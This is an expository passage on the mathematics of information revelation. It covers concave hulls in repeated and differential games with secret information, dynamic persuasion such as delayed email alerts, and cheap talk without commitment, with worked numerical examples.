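The concavity of v_T also explains why the value never rises with T. By concavity, the average of v_T over the posteriors is at most v_T(p). Suppose that v_T is nowhere above v_{T−1}, and consider the game with T + 1 stages. After the first stage, T stages remain. We can value one of them at no more than v_T(p) and the other T − 1 at no more than the average of v_{T−1} over the posteriors. The first stage and those T − 1 stages together form a T-stage game, which is worth T × v_T(p) in total. The whole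 game is therefore worth at most (T + 1) × v_T(p), so v_{T+1}(p) is at most v_T(p). The same argument shows that v_2 is at most v_1, with no earlier assumption needed.

The informed player can use his advantage fully only once, so adding stages spreads the benefit over a longer game.

### The hull at every instant

In a differential game, players steer continuously, like a footballer dodging a defender, and their positions determine the cost. In 2007, Pierre Cardaliaguet proved that such games have a value when one player has a secret. The informed player wants to minimize his cost, so the convex hull replaces the concave hull. The convex hull, written vex, is the largest convex function that is never above a given one.

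The main assumption, Isaacs' condition, is that at each instant it makes no difference whether the attacker or the defender commits first to a direction and speed. Neither player then needs to randomize just to keep a current move unpredictable, but the attacker may still randomize to control what his movement reveals.

Divide time into short steps of length τ. Let z be the players' positions and velocities, and let p be the defender's belief about the attacker's type, such as which target he is heading for. At the end of the game, the value V is the expected final cost. Working backward from there,

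V(t, z, p) = vex over p of [min over a, max over d, of V(t + τ, z′, p) + running cost during the step]

where a and d are the attacker's and defender's controls and z′ is where they lead. The expression in brackets is the attacker's cost if he reveals nothing during this step. Taking the hull then allows him to split the belief. Each step is a version of the one-move game above, with the attacker moving and the defender replying. As τ shrinks, the computed value converges to the value of the continuous game.

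The attacker reads his strategy from the hull as follows:

1. If the function in brackets equals its hull at the current belief, all types use the same control and reveal nothing.
2. Otherwise, he finds the points p_j where the hull touches the function, and the weights λ_j with which they average to p.
3. For each p_j, he finds the control a_j that solves the problem in brackets at that belief.
4. If his type is i, he uses a_j with probability λ_j × p_j(i) ÷ p(i).

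In a long repeated game, the informed player needs to split his opponent's belief only at the start. In a differential game, he may have to wait before splitting it, and may have to do so more than once, because the value of the secret changes with time and position.

### When should an attacker reveal his target?

A game that G. Hexner published in 1979 shows how the timing works. The target is at one of two places, and only the attacker knows which. He wants to finish closer to it than the defender does, and the effort of moving lowers each player's payoff.

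The game reduces to each player's choice of an aim at every moment. An aim of 1 means steering for one target, −1 means steering for the other, and 0 means steering for the point midway between them. If the true target is θ, the attacker's cost per unit of time is

d₁(t) × (attacker's aim − θ)² − d₂(t) × (defender's aim − θ)²

The weights d₁ and d₂ measure how much each player loses by steering toward the wrong place at time t. After the attacker reveals the target, both players aim at it and the loss is zero. Until then, both aim at the average target. If p is the probability that the target is −1, the expected squared error is 4p(1 − p), so the attacker's loss per unit of time is 4p(1 − p) × (d₁ − d₂).

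Hiding therefore helps the attacker while d₁ is below d₂, because misdirection costs the defender more than it costs him. Suppose the game lasts one unit of time, d₁ − d₂ = t − 0.4, and the targets are equally likely:

| Attacker reveals the target at time | His total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| Never | 0.10 |

The backward step gives the same answer. After time 0.4, hiding for another instant would add a positive multiple of the concave function 4p(1 − p). Its convex hull is the chord between p = 0 and p = 1, so the attacker should reveal the target. Before 0.4, the multiple is negative and the function is convex, so he should reveal nothing. For any belief p, the value at a time t before 0.4 is −2p(1 − p)(0.4 − t)², which is −0.08 at the start when p = 1/2.

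In Hexner's general solution, the critical time is when the running total of d₁ − d₂ is lowest. This total may rise temporarily and then fall again, so the attacker may need to keep hiding through a period when hiding worsens the attacker's payoff.

### What the uninformed player can calculate

The defender can't safely use the same recursion, because it relies on a belief that is correct only if she knows the attacker's plan. In a long repeated game, an approachability strategy avoids this problem by keeping the average payoff in each state below a ceiling. For games with a fixed end, Bernard De Meyer introduced a dual game in 1996 in which such ceilings replace the belief.

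In the beer-quiche game with a prior of 1/3, the line that touches the hull is (5/2)p − 1. Its height is 3/2 where the player is certainly tough and −1 where he is certainly weak, and these are the opponent's upper limits on each type's payoff. After beer, bullying gives the tough type 2 and the weak type −2, while deferring gives them 1 and 0. Each reply exceeds one limit, but an even mixture gives exactly 3/2 and −1. After quiche, bullying gives 1 and −1, which are within the limits, so she can always bully. She can find this best strategy without calculating a belief.

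Just as the informed player splits a belief, the uninformed player splits a list of payoff ceilings when she mixes after beer. She replaces the ceilings (3/2, −1) with (2, −2) when she bullies and (1, 0) when she defers, and the two pairs average to the original.

In a differential game, the attacker minimizes cost, so the defender's limits are floors. She has one for each type and wants the attacker's cost as that type to reach it. In the dual game, the attacker can choose his type, and the defender tries to minimize the largest shortfall. After each step, she subtracts from each floor the running cost that the attacker would have incurred as that type. If her initial floors are the corner heights of a plane that touches V from below at the prior, her best strategy in the dual game is also best in the original game.

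With I types, the attacker needs at most I different controls at any moment, for the same reason that a sender needs no more messages than there are states. The defender may need I + 1, because her floors are I independent numbers, while beliefs must sum to 1 and so have one fewer dimension. In Hexner's game, she doesn't need to randomize at all.

### Solving larger games

Large games are easier to solve when each player has only a few possible actions. Standard solvers for games with hidden information consider every available action, and a player who can move in any direction at any speed has infinitely many. A programmer can replace these with a finite list, but a short list may omit the right move, and adding more actions slows the calculation.

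Ghimire and colleagues first applied the backward step to a simplified football matchup in 2024. Each player had a two-dimensional position and velocity, so the game had eight dimensions, and the attacker received an infinite penalty if the defender caught him. They proved that games with such constraints still have a value. They then trained one neural network for each of ten time steps to approximate the value, and computed the hull on a grid of 101 beliefs. They showed that the error from using a grid is at most twice the grid spacing times the steepness of the value function.

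Hexner's solution would have led the attacker into the defender in this game. In the computed solution, the attacker avoided her while heading for his target, and randomized to control what she learned. He tended to hide his target when he was about equally far from both possible targets. The approximation was less accurate for the defender, whose dual problem has an extra dimension.

A later algorithm searches directly for the few controls and probabilities that each player needs. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, tested it on Hexner's game. In a one-step version, they compared it with three methods that choose from a fixed list of actions, including CFR+, a member of the CFR family of algorithms used in the strongest poker programs. As the list grew from 16 actions to 144, those three methods needed more computation, but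 the new algorithm did not. In a four-step version, it found much better strategies than Deep-CFR, which combines CFR with neural networks.

The smaller problem is still hard in some respects. The search for the best probabilities has a convex structure when the list of actions is fixed, but loses it when the algorithm must also find the actions. Ghimire and colleagues report that the worst-case running time of their optimization method grows with the fourth power of the required precision. For CFR methods, it grows with the number of actions times the square of the precision. The new approach is therefore most attractive when there are many possible actions and few types.

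American football is one such game. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a play with 22 players and ten time steps, treating each team as one player. The offense secretly chooses one of two types of play, a power run or a pass. Even if each dimension of movement allowed only ten values, an ordinary game tree would have about 10^440 branches. With two types, the offense needs at most two team movements at each step and the defense at most three, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 sequences for the offense and 3^10 = 59,049 for the defense. The researchers solved the game in less than 30 minutes on a laptop.

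In Ghimire and colleagues' solution, the offense hides its play for 0.5 seconds. They describe this as similar to a reported figure of 1.0 second, although it is half as long. Smaller games with known solutions provide more direct evidence for the method. In those games, they found it more accurate and efficient than six existing algorithms, including CFR+, Deep-CFR and the reinforcement learning method PPO.

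The theory behind these results assumes that movement is deterministic and both sides see it perfectly. If a player can slip, or a defender can misread a movement, the attacker cannot choose the resulting beliefs exactly. The backward step then gives only a lower bound on his cost.

### Secrets on both sides

Aumann and Maschler also studied long zero-sum games in which each player knows something the other does not. The state has two independent parts. The row player knows whether the first is a or a′, and the column player knows whether the second is b or b′. Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b, and let u(p, q) be the value if both players ignore what they know.

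The row player can now split p, and the column player can split q. He wants a high payoff, so he takes the concave hull in p, written cav_I. She wants a low one, so she takes the convex hull in q, written vex_II. The order of these two operations can change the result:

- The most that the row player can guarantee is cav_I vex_II u(p, q), called the maxmin.
- The least to which the column player can hold him is vex_II cav_I u(p, q), called the minmax.

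In the maxmin, the row player in effect splits p first, and the column player then chooses how to split q at each resulting belief. In the minmax, the column player splits q first and the row player responds. Each player would rather respond to the other's information than reveal information first, so the maxmin is never above the minmax. If the maxmin and minmax are equal, the long game has a value.

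Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir found in 1971 that they can differ. Renault gives one of their examples, in which the column player has four columns. The payoffs to the row player, from left to right, are:

| State | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| a and b′ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ and b | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ and b′ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

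Averaging over the four states turns Top into (p − q) times the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1, and Bottom into (1 − p − q) times the pattern 1, −1, −1, 1. Whatever the signs of these two multipliers, one of the four columns makes both rows bad for the row player. He does best to play the row with the smaller multiplier, so

u(p, q) = −(the smaller of |p − q| and |1 − p − q|)

Let p and q both be 1/2, where u is 0. If the row player reveals nothing, the column player can hold him to −1/2 by revealing her part of the state. If he reveals his part, she can still hold him to −1/2 by revealing nothing. His best plan is to move p to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. At either belief, she can hold him to −1/4 but no lower, so the maxmin is −1/4.

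Now suppose she has to reveal information first. Whatever belief q she produces, he can split p = 1/2 into q and 1 − q with equal probability. Both beliefs make u equal to 0, its maximum, so the minmax is 0. He can guarantee himself at most −1/4, but she cannot hold him below 0, so the long game has no value.

### The value when the end is known

A game with a fixed number of stages does have a value, even with secrets on both sides, because the minimax theorem applies. This value, v_T(p, q), is concave in p and convex in q. Mertens and Zamir proved that it converges as T grows, with an error of order 1/√T, and that its limit f is the only continuous function that satisfies both of these equations:

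f = vex_II max(u, f)

f = cav_I min(u, f)

The equations determine who has to reveal information. Where u is above f, ignoring both secrets would give the row player too much, so the column player must split q. Where u is below f, the row player must split p. Where the two are equal, both can ignore their secrets.

In the example above, solving the equations gives f(1/2, 1/2) = −1/8, halfway between the maxmin and the minmax. At these beliefs, u is 0, so the column player has to reveal something. She can move q to 3/8 or 5/8, and u is −1/8 at either belief.

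The row player gains nothing by responding as he did in the calculation of the minmax, because the column player can respond in turn. If q is 3/8, the row player could split p into 3/8 and 5/8, where u is again 0. The column player could then split q further, into 1/4 and 1/2, and u would return to −1/8. Because both players can keep responding, neither gets the full advantage of going last.

The strategies that achieve v_T can depend on T. When both players know when the game ends, a player who waits too long to use a secret loses the chance to benefit from it. The maxmin and minmax require a single strategy that works in every sufficiently long game, so the opponent can wait until that strategy has revealed almost all the information it ever will. As a result, the payoff with a known deadline approaches −1/8 as the game gets longer, while the endless game has a maxmin of −1/4 and a minmax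 of 0.

Mertens and Zamir's results also hold when the two secrets are correlated. An action can then change beliefs about both parts of the state, so the hulls must use only the beliefs that each player's actions can produce.

Rida Laraki and others, whom Renault cites, have also studied the pair of equations separately from repeated games. One approach uses a splitting game, which has no rows or columns. At each stage, one player splits p, the other splits q, and the payoff is u at the resulting beliefs. Laraki used the long-run behavior of such games to prove that the equations have a continuous solution in a more general setting.

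## How should information be released over time when the state keeps changing?

In the settings so far, the state is drawn once and never changes. But many senders report on something that keeps changing, such as an inbox, a market or traffic. The receiver's information then goes out of date, and the sender has to decide in every period how much to tell her.

Suppose the state follows a Markov chain, which means that the chances of each state tomorrow depend only on the state today. The sender watches it change and commits in advance to a rule for his messages in every period. The receiver knows the rule and is short-sighted, so she takes whatever action is best for her today. The sender's problem then has a compact solution:

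V(p) = cav [(1 − δ) × v(p) + δ × V(f(p))]

- V(p) is the sender's best long-run payoff when the receiver starts a period with belief p, before she hears today's message.
- v(p) is today's payoff if the message leaves her with belief p.
- f(p) is the belief with which she will start tomorrow if today's message leaves her at p. It differs from p because the state may change overnight.
- δ, between 0 and 1, measures the sender's patience. The factor 1 − δ turns the total into an average, so that earning 1 in every period gives V = 1.

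The bracket is the sender's value from leaving the receiver at a given belief, including today's payoff and all later ones. The sender can split the receiver's starting belief before she acts, so his value is the concave hull of the bracket. The recursion for zero-sum repeated games is similar but also includes an opponent's reply.

V appears on both sides of the formula, so we compute it by putting any bounded guess into the right side and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ. If δ is 0, the formula reduces to cav v, the one-shot answer. It also gives cav v if the state never changes, because the sender can then split the belief once and stay silent.

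When the state changes over time, Bayes' rule requires the receiver's average belief to follow the path it would have taken if the sender had said nothing, rather than stay at the prior.

### An alert that comes late

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a worker who stops to check her email when she thinks a message is likely enough to be waiting. The sender can see her inbox and wants her to keep working. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a new email each minute, she starts out certain that the inbox is empty, and she checks when p, her belief that an email is waiting, exceeds 0.5. The sender's payoff v is then 1 for p up to 0.5 and 0 above it. If the sender tells her nothing, after a minute her belief moves from p to f(p) = p + 0.1 × (1 − p).

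If the sender stays silent, the receiver's belief climbs from 0 to 0.1, 0.19, 0.27 and so on. It reaches 0.52 in the eighth minute, and she stops.

The sender can do better once the receiver's belief gets close to the threshold. If she ends one minute at exactly 0.5, she starts the next at 0.55. He splits this belief into 0.5, with weight 0.9, and certainty that an email is waiting, with weight 0.1. In 100 such cases, 55 have an email waiting. He beeps in 10 of those 55, and in the other 90 cases she hears nothing. Of these 90, 45 have an email, so her belief is 0.5 again and she keeps working. He can repeat this every minute, and she works for another 10 minutes on average from the time she reaches 0.5.

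Here is how long she works on average under different policies:

| Policy | Minutes of work |
|---|---|
| No alerts | 7 |
| Instant alert for every email | 10 |
| Instant alert for a random four emails in five | 11.6 |
| Alert six minutes after the first email | 16 |
| Best policy | 16.6 |

Like the prosecutor's perfect investigation, the instant alert reveals more than it needs to. When the worker hears nothing, she is certain the inbox is empty, although a belief of 0.5 would have been enough to keep her working. Random alerts make silence less reassuring, so the sender gives away less. But her doubts keep growing, and after 32 minutes without an alert she stops working.

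If the beep is delayed by six minutes, then while she hears no beep she knows only that the inbox was empty six minutes ago, and her belief that an email is waiting stays at 0.47. A seven-minute delay would keep it at 0.52, so the best policy lies between the two. In Ely's continuous-time version, a fixed delay is exactly optimal if it equals the time her belief would take to rise from 0 to the threshold without any information.

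Ely shows that the delay must shrink over time if the worker checks only when she expects at least two emails. The longer she has waited, the surer she is that one has already come, and the less time it takes her to suspect a second.

Suppose instead that a colleague sometimes empties a shared inbox, but so rarely that, without messages from the sender, the receiver's belief that an email is waiting would settle above 0.5. Once she is certain that an email is waiting, the sender has to bring her back to work. If her belief has drifted down from 1 to 0.96, the inbox is empty in 4 cases out of 100. He sends an all-clear in those 4 cases and in 4 of the 96 where an email is waiting, so she returns to work in 8 cases.

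Many apps instead want users to check more often. Iyer and Zhong (2021), in *Pushing Notifications as Dynamic Information Design*, find conditions under which a firm can increase checking by adding phantom notifications or muting some real ones, even though its users understand the policy.

### When the best policy for today is best overall

In the email example, the sender never has to give up payoff now to get more later. Whatever he does, the receiver's average belief after n minutes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the sender's expected payoff in that minute can't exceed the concave hull of v at that belief. The best policy reaches this limit in every minute.

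Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, ask how general this is. In their model, an advisor earns a fee each time an investor invests, which the investor does whenever the expected return is not negative. They call a policy greedy if it maximizes the chance of investment today and, subject to that, reveals as little as possible. Under such a policy, the advisor reveals nothing when the investor is already willing to invest, since he could reveal the same information tomorrow.

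The greedy policy is always optimal in their model when there are two states, however patient the advisor is, but it can fail badly when there are three. In one example, there are 100 projects, of which 2 are good and 98 are bad. A good project earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a mediocre one loses 1/99. In each period, every good or bad project has a one-half chance of becoming permanently mediocre.

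The greedy advisor recommends the 2 good projects together with 2 bad ones. Investors then know that the other 96 are bad and will never invest in them, so he gets at most 4 investments in any period. If he says nothing for one period, he will have 1 good project, 50 mediocre ones and 49 bad ones. One good project can make up for the losses on 99 mediocre ones, so he can then recommend all 51 good and mediocre projects together. He should wait even if he values the next period only a tenth as much as this one.

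The example depends on an unusual starting point. Renault and colleagues consider chains in which shocks arrive at random and redraw the state from a fixed distribution. If the investor's initial belief equals that distribution, the greedy policy is optimal for any number of states. From any other initial belief, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy.

A third action can also make the greedy policy fail, even with two states. In another of Ely's examples, the worker concentrates fully when she is certain that the inbox is empty, which is worth 5/4 to the sender instead of 1. The greedy policy would split a low belief into 0 and 0.5. But a worker at 0.5 needs beeps from the next moment on to keep working, while a worker at a lower belief will work for a while without them. The sender therefore does better to split the belief into 0 and something below 0.5, stay silent until the higher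 belief reaches 0.5, and only then use delayed beeps.

Patience may not raise the sender's average payoff. Suppose the initial belief is the chain's invariant distribution, which the state's movements leave unchanged. The receiver's average belief is then the same in every period, so the sender can never average more than cav v at that belief, which is what he would earn if he cared only about today. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves that his average payoff never rises as δ increases. The receiver remembers what he told her, which limits what he can do later. The proof uses a modified game in which chance sometimes erases her memory, so that he can start afresh.

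From other starting beliefs, patience can help the sender. If the receiver is initially certain of a state in which she does nothing for him, no message can benefit him today, but he may benefit once the state has had time to change.

### Promises to a forward-looking receiver

A receiver who cares about the future may take a worse action today in return for information tomorrow. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) gives the example of a leaker who promises a news outlet further leaks in exchange for slanted coverage.

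In a two-period version of Ball's model, the state is a number whose second value is ρ times the first plus a random shock with variance σ². The receiver loses the squared distance between her action and the state. The sender wants her action to exceed the state by β. If the receiver were short-sighted, she would always choose her best estimate of the state, and the sender would tell her everything, because her errors hurt them both.

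But the sender can see her actions, so he can make the second period's information a reward. He recommends an action that is b above her estimate. If she takes it, he will tell her the state in the second period, and if she doesn't, he will tell her nothing. Let s be the variance that remains in her belief after the first message. Without further information, her expected loss in the second period would be ρ²s + σ². If she discounts that period by δ, she therefore obeys when

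b² ≤ δ × (ρ²s + σ²)

The left side is what obeying costs her today, and the right side is what the promised information is worth. The more she knows now, the less she needs tomorrow's report, and the less she will concede for it. Let β be 3, let δ, ρ and σ² all be 1, and let the initial variance be 2. The sender's loss in the first period is (3 − b)² + s:

| What he reveals in the first period | Remaining variance s | Largest b she accepts | His loss |
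|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no promise | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Everything | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The best amount | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 2 | 1.73 | 3.61 |

The promise more than halves the sender's loss even when he reveals everything, because the receiver can't predict the coming shock. He gains a little more by withholding some information from her.

In the full model, time is continuous and the relationship never ends. If β is large, the sender's best policy is to report old values of the state, with a delay that shrinks to zero after a finite time. From then on the receiver always knows the current state, but she still shifts her action toward the sender's preference, because he would otherwise hide all future changes from her. In one of Ball's numerical examples, the sender wants a shift of 3. If the receiver is uncertain enough at the start, she shifts her action by the full 3, but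 the shift falls to 1 by the time she is fully informed.

A sender with several facts to report should reveal the short-lived ones first. He should hold back the persistent ones because they stay useful for longer, which makes them better rewards.

The belief alone no longer summarizes everything relevant about the past, because at the same belief the sender may have to give the receiver a great deal of information or none, depending on what he promised earlier. A recursion for this problem needs a second variable, the future payoff he has promised her.

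Promising future information doesn't always help the sender. Ball reports that a working-paper version of *Beeps* found the same optimal policy for a forward-looking worker as for a myopic one, and attributes this to the worker having only two actions.

Other models let the receiver choose when to stop and make a final decision, like a jury that can wait for more evidence. Future information is then a reward for waiting. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) shows that the sender doesn't need the power to commit to what he will reveal later. Whether he should release information gradually or all at once can depend on his attitude to risk. In a model by Chen and Liu (2026), he weighs the average stopping time against how uncertain that time is.

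### Advice that affects where the receiver goes next

So far, the state has changed by itself. In a Markov decision process, the receiver's actions also affect the situation she faces next. For example, when a driver uses a navigation app, each turn she takes determines which road she is on next. Both sides can see her position, but at each step only the sender sees a further fact, such as the traffic ahead. Computer scientists call persuasion in this setting a Markov persuasion process.

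*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how a far-sighted receiver can exploit good advice. At the start, she can choose between two gambles. One wins 1 and the other loses 1, and only the sender knows which. After either gamble, she can go on to the sender's target or return to the start. Both players discount payoffs by half at each step.

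If the sender always reveals the winning gamble, a short-sighted receiver takes it and moves on to the target, which gives the sender a payoff of 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps returning for more advice, and the sender gets only 4/3. He can make returning less attractive by giving her mostly random advice, but he does better by revealing the winning gamble and threatening to stop advising her if she turns back. She then takes the same path as the short-sighted receiver, and he gets 6 again.

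Gan and colleagues show that an algorithm can find the best policy for a short-sighted receiver in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a far-sighted receiver, they consider policies without memory, in which the advice depends only on her current position and the hidden fact. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff, where n is the number of positions at which the sender has something to reveal.

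Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, argue against looking for policies without memory. In their example, the best such policy earns the sender 25, while one that depends on the receiver's past route earns 30. They compare the sender to a ride-sharing platform that wants drivers at a distant airport. A platform without memory has to treat drivers there alike, whether or not they brought a passenger. A driver who brought one has already been paid for the trip, so a platform with memory can offer her a cheap fare next. A driver who went there empty wouldn't have come without the promise of a lucrative fare.

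The platform needs to remember only how much it has promised each driver, not every possible route, which would take far too much space. Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm uses this to work backward from the last step. For each position and each promised amount, rounded to a grid, it computes the most the sender can earn while keeping the promise. It finds a policy that earns the sender at least as much as the best fully persuasive one, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. The tradeoff is that the receiver may be able to gain up to ε by ignoring the advice.

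## What can a sender achieve without commitment?

If the prosecutor could see each defendant's test result in private and then tell the judge whatever he liked, he would report a flag every time. The judge would expect this and ignore him. The concave hull gives the sender's best payoff only if he has committed in advance not to lie this way, and economists disagree about how often real senders can do that.

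### When can senders bind themselves?

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of commitment. The law binds some senders. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates the Constitution if he fails to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. The prosecutor will disclose the unfavorable evidence voluntarily, so the judge sees everything. Published rules bind other senders, such as a school with a grading policy or an agency that rates hospitals. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. In a public taste test or a free software trial, customers see the result for themselves.

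The sender doesn't need a duty to disclose, as long as he can't lie. Suppose the prosecutor may withhold a result or describe it vaguely, but can say only what he can prove. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the possible outcomes are the same as before, provided the judge knows which investigation he chose. If he keeps quiet, she infers that the test cleared the defendant, because he would have shown her a flag. This reasoning fails if he can investigate in secret. If a company can secretly run ten trials and publish one, its audience learns nothing from its silence about the other nine.

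A public tally of messages can also replace commitment. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) cites work by Lin and Liu on senders who can tamper with individual messages but not with how often they send each one. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, he can achieve everything he could with commitment. A prosecutor who must flag exactly 60 defendants in 100 gains nothing by swapping a guilty one for an innocent one, so he has no reason to depart from the test he announced.

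But many senders, such as candidates and partisan broadcasters, face no such constraints and can usually say anything. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) argues that the insights from models with commitment are mainly technical, and that these models are poorly suited to explaining most of the evidence on campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. It lists four other reasons why a rational audience might listen: the message may be costly to send, the sender and audience may share some interests, the audience may be able to check the claims, or the sender may care about his reputation.

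Even when commitment is unrealistic, the concave hull is useful as an upper limit on the sender's expected payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can give the sender more.

### Why the sender must be indifferent

Cheap talk is the opposite extreme. The sender sees the state and then sends any message he likes. The message needs no proof and doesn't directly affect his payoff. If his payoff depends only on the receiver's action, then in every state he will send whichever message gets the response he likes best, so he will use two different messages only if they give him the same payoff.

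Without commitment, the prosecutor gets no convictions. The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty averages 0.3 across messages, so at least one message leaves it at 0.3 or lower, and she acquits. Every other message he uses must also lead to acquittal, because he would always switch to a message that led to conviction.

Other senders do better. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which it is. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she passes neither. She passes a reform only if she is at least 3/4 sure that it is good, as she would if her payoff were 1 from passing a good reform, −3 from passing a bad one and 0 from passing neither. If p is the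 probability that reform 2 is good, the think tank's payoff v(p) is 1 up to p = 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upward.

If the think tank told the truth and the lawmaker believed it, the think tank would want to recommend reform 2 every time. In equilibrium, its recommendation of reform 2 is less reliable. Suppose that each reform is the good one in 30 of 60 cases. The think tank recommends reform 2 in all 30 cases where that reform is good and in 10 of the others, and it recommends reform 1 in the remaining 20. After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker believes that reform 2 is good with probability 30/40 = 3/4. This leaves her indifferent between passing it and not, and she passes it half the time. The think tank therefore expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation and is willing to keep to this pattern.

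| | Think tank's payoff | Lawmaker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap talk | 1 | 1/3 |
| Commitment to the whole truth | 3/2 | 1 |
| Commitment to the best signal | 5/3 | 1/3 |

The best signal under commitment sends the same messages with the same probabilities as cheap talk. The think tank gains 2/3 from commitment because the lawmaker can pass reform 2 every time the think tank recommends it. Without commitment, she has to reject that recommendation half the time to remove the think tank's temptation to lie.

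These refusals are wasteful, because both sides would do better if the think tank told the truth and the lawmaker acted on it. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, prove under mild assumptions that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, cheap talk that changes what the receiver does always involves this kind of waste. Some other pattern of actions would make one side better off without hurting the other.

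### The quasiconcave envelope

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the quasiconcave envelope of v gives the most he can earn from cheap talk. This envelope is the smallest quasiconcave function that is never below v. A function is quasiconcave if, for any two beliefs q and r, its value at every belief between them is at least the smaller of its values at q and r. Its graph may rise and then fall, but it can't dip between two higher points.

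A sender with commitment can use any chord between points on the graph of v, but with cheap talk he can use only horizontal ones, because all his messages must give him the same payoff. In the think tank's case, the quasiconcave envelope fills the dip in the middle of v up to a height of 1, while the concave hull rises along the line 1 + 4p/3 until it reaches 2 at p = 3/4. The prosecutor's v never dips, so it equals its quasiconcave envelope.

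The proof starts with the sender's worst message. A signal secures a payoff s if v is at least s at every posterior it produces. In an equilibrium worth s, every message yields s, so the signal secures s. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, conversely, if a signal secures s and s is at least v(prior), there is an equilibrium worth s. Suppose some of the signal's messages are worth more than s. The sender can make each of these less informative, which moves its posterior in a straight line toward the prior. The payoff at the prior is at most s, so at some point on that line the receiver's response can give the sender exactly s, if necessary because she mixes two actions she is indifferent between. In the example, telling the whole truth secures 1, and making the recommendation of reform 2 less informative until the belief falls from 1 to 3/4 gives the equilibrium above.

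The sender's best payoff is therefore the highest that any signal can secure. As a function of the prior, it is the lowest quasiconcave function that is never below v. It is never below v because the sender can stay silent. It is quasiconcave because, when the prior is an average of q and r, he can split the belief into q and r and then use the best signal at each, which secures the smaller of the two best payoffs. To show that it is the lowest such function, let f be any quasiconcave function that is never below v. For any signal, f(prior) is at least the lowest value of f among the posteriors, which is at least the lowest value of v among them. No signal can therefore secure more than f(prior).

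With finitely many states and actions, commitment gives the sender strictly more than cheap talk at almost every prior, unless cheap talk already gives him the highest payoff he could get at any belief. Where the envelope of cheap-talk payoffs is flat and below that maximum, a chord sloping up to the maximum passes above it, and the sender can achieve the payoffs on that chord with commitment.

The sender can do better when his payoff varies more smoothly with the receiver's beliefs. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, which they take from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller wants a customer to buy any one of several products. He can credibly tell her which is best, since he doesn't care which she buys. Suppose there are two products, and their values to her and the value of her outside option are all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. She knows only her outside option.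 With no advice, she expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. After his recommendation, she expects the recommended product to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3, which is the most the seller could achieve even with commitment.

The theorem fails if the sender's payoff depends on the state, because a message that is best in one state may not be best in another. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) finds that the sender's best payoff then has no fixed relation to the quasiconcave envelope, although it still can't exceed the concave hull. Even small changes in the sender's preferences can matter, because the think tank is willing to mix only when there is an exact tie. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that no equilibrium with real communication survives every small change in these preferences, but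 that the sender's best equilibria survive some ranges of such changes.

### A source that may be corrupted

Many institutions are only partly independent of the sender. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who publicly commissions a report from such an institution. With probability c, the institution is independent and follows the announced signal. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver sees the message but can't tell whether the sender chose it.

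In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. After the report, the firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and 0 if it is lower. With full credibility, the head of state would choose a report that moves the firm's belief to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, which gives an average investment of 1.5.

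| Chance that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

An example with 12 economies, 6 good and 6 bad, shows why investment drops so suddenly. If c is 2/3, the leader controls the report in 4 cases, 2 of each kind, and always announces good news. Even if the bank reveals the truth in the other 8, the firm hears good news in 8 cases in total, of which 6 are truly good, exactly the 3/4 it needs for a large investment. If the leader interfered any more often, good news could never trigger a large investment, and he would do best to say nothing.

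The table also shows that the firm can gain when the bank becomes less credible. As c falls from 3/4 to 2/3, the leader has to commission a more revealing report to keep good news persuasive. The firm gains more from the extra information than it loses from the leader's interference.

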